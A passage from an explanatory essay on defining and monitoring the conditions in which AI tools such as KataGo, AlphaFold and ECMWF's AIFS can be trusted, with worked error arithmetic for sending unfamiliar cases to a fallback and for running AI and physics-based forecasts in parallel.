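Go has far too many positions for this method. Each of the board's 361 points can be empty, black or white, which gives about 10¹⁷² arrangements before the rules exclude any. Developers can test only a tiny sample, so they have to group positions by features they expect to matter.

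### Missing variables and a changing world

The developers may not know which features matter. In early 2022, a careful statement of where KataGo could be trusted might have specified the board size, the scoring rules and a minimum number of visits. The cyclic attack works within all those limits, because nobody had listed ring-shaped groups as a variable. Once people knew about rings, they could exclude them or train on them. The OECD guidance suggests a similar exclusion rule when a model repeatedly fails on one kind of chemical. But excluding rings would not have ruled out the gift attack, which does not depend on a ring.

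Sometimes researchers know of a variable that predicts a tool's accuracy well, but users can't measure it beforehand. One example is how closely a ligand's true pose resembles poses in the training data. A developer would have to define where the tool can be trusted using information users already have, such as the protein and the ligand's chemical structure, which may predict accuracy less well.

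*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) reports that EASA sets objectives but gives developers limited guidance on turning assumptions about a whole aircraft system into an operational design domain for a neural network.

The range of conditions in which a tool can be trusted can also change when the tool itself does not. Hospitals buy new scanners, drug chemists move to new families of molecules, a warming climate produces record-breaking weather more often, and opponents learn. For this reason, EASA asks in its September paper how operators will detect drift in the data and falling performance after approval. Monitoring performance works best when the right answer is soon known, as with forecasts of tomorrow's temperature. A laboratory that never determines a protein's structure by experiment may not find out that AlphaFold's prediction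 was wrong.

### Sending doubtful cases to a fallback

If nobody can specify in advance where the tool is reliable, its users can run a detector to try to identify unfamiliar cases as they arrive and send them to another method. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, the specialist erred on 1% of the 9,980 ordinary cases and 60% of the 20 unfamiliar ones, while the fallback erred on 2% of each group.

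Suppose a detector flags 16 of the 20 unfamiliar cases and 5% of the ordinary ones. It then sends 515 cases to the fallback, of which 499 are false alarms. If the specialist's error rate within each kind is the same for flagged and unflagged cases, the change in total errors is

9,980 · a · (0.02 − 0.01) − 20 · d · (0.60 − 0.02)

where a is the share of ordinary cases flagged and d is the share of unfamiliar cases flagged. False alarms add about 5 errors, because the fallback is slightly worse on ordinary cases. Correct alarms prevent about 9. The total therefore falls from about 112 to about 108, while errors on unfamiliar cases fall from 12 to under 3.

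If errors on unfamiliar cases do more damage, as they might in a hurricane, the small change in total errors leaves out most of the detector's benefit. But the detector has to be fairly good, because total errors would rise if it flagged more than about 9.3% of ordinary cases. They would also rise, to about 116, if it kept the 5% false-alarm rate but caught only 2 of the 20 unfamiliar cases. It could easily miss that many if it relied on a score such as pLDDT, which barely changes with many harmful mutations.

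Testing the detector is hard too. If it caught 16 of 20 unfamiliar cases in a trial, its true detection rate could be from about 56% to 94%, at the 95% confidence level. That range applies only to the kinds of unfamiliar case in the trial.

The calculation also holds only if the fallback still works. An organisation may shut the fallback down to save money once the specialist performs better on average, or use it so rarely that its operators lose practice. The table shows a hypothetical case in which lack of practice raises the fallback's error rate from 2% to 10%.

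| Arrangement | Errors on ordinary cases | Errors on unfamiliar cases | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist alone | 99.8 | 12.0 | 111.8 |
| Detector with a working fallback | 104.8 | 2.7 | 107.5 |
| Detector with an unpractised fallback | 144.7 | 4.0 | 148.7 |
| Detector with no fallback, flagged cases left unanswered | 94.8 | 2.4 | 97.2, plus 515 cases without an answer |

The arrangement stops reducing total errors once the fallback's error rate passes about 2.8%, which takes only a modest loss of skill. At a 10% error rate, it is still worthwhile if an error on an unfamiliar case does more than about 5.6 times the damage of an ordinary error. Without a fallback, users can either ignore the warnings and return to 112 errors, or leave 515 cases unanswered. Leaving cases unanswered may be acceptable in a laboratory that can wait for an experiment, but not for a pilot about to collide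 with another aircraft.

EASA warned in its September paper that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It asks whether the human's role is realistic in abnormal conditions, and counts training, override and recovery as part of human oversight. An organisation could keep its operators in practice by sending them a random share of ordinary cases. At a 2% error rate, sending another 500 cases would add about 5 errors, which would cancel the reduction in total errors but keep the protection on unfamiliar cases.

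### Running two forecasts side by side

Another option is to run both methods on every case. If the two methods' errors in the example were independent, both would be wrong on about 2 of the 10,000 cases, and exactly one would be wrong on about 307. Someone who could resolve those disagreements would avoid nearly all the errors. The fallback would also stay in regular use, so a decline in its performance would show up in the comparison.

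Real methods are rarely that independent, and resolving a disagreement takes time and skill. If nobody can tell which method is right, the comparison gives only a warning.

ECMWF, the European forecasting centre, runs its AI model, AIFS, alongside its physics-based model. AIFS became operational in February 2025, and an AI ensemble followed that July. Forecasters can compare the AI and physics-based forecasts before deciding whether to issue a warning.

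The two kinds of forecast share some sources of error. ECMWF trained AIFS largely on ERA5, a dataset it produced with an older version of its physics-based model. AIFS also starts from the same operational analysis as the physics-based forecast, so an error in that analysis can make both forecasts wrong. The physics-based system takes far more computing than AIFS, but it is harder to retire because AIFS would need another source of starting conditions.

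Zhongwei Zhang, who led the April 2026 study of record-breaking weather, advises against relying only on AI for high-risk uses. In a press release from his institute, KIT, titled *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026), the researchers recommend running AI and physics-based models in parallel while developing hybrids and adding simulated extremes to the training data. The University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes* says the AI models need more evaluation and improvement before anyone uses them autonomously in early warning systems.

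The study's critics mostly give advice about testing. They favour probability forecasts and scores that also count false alarms, and Wessel and colleagues want more experiments that leave extreme events out of the training data.

These positions are compatible in practice. A weather agency that accepts the critics' results could give AI ensembles more weight for record heat a few days ahead and still rely on the physics-based ensemble for a hurricane's strongest winds.
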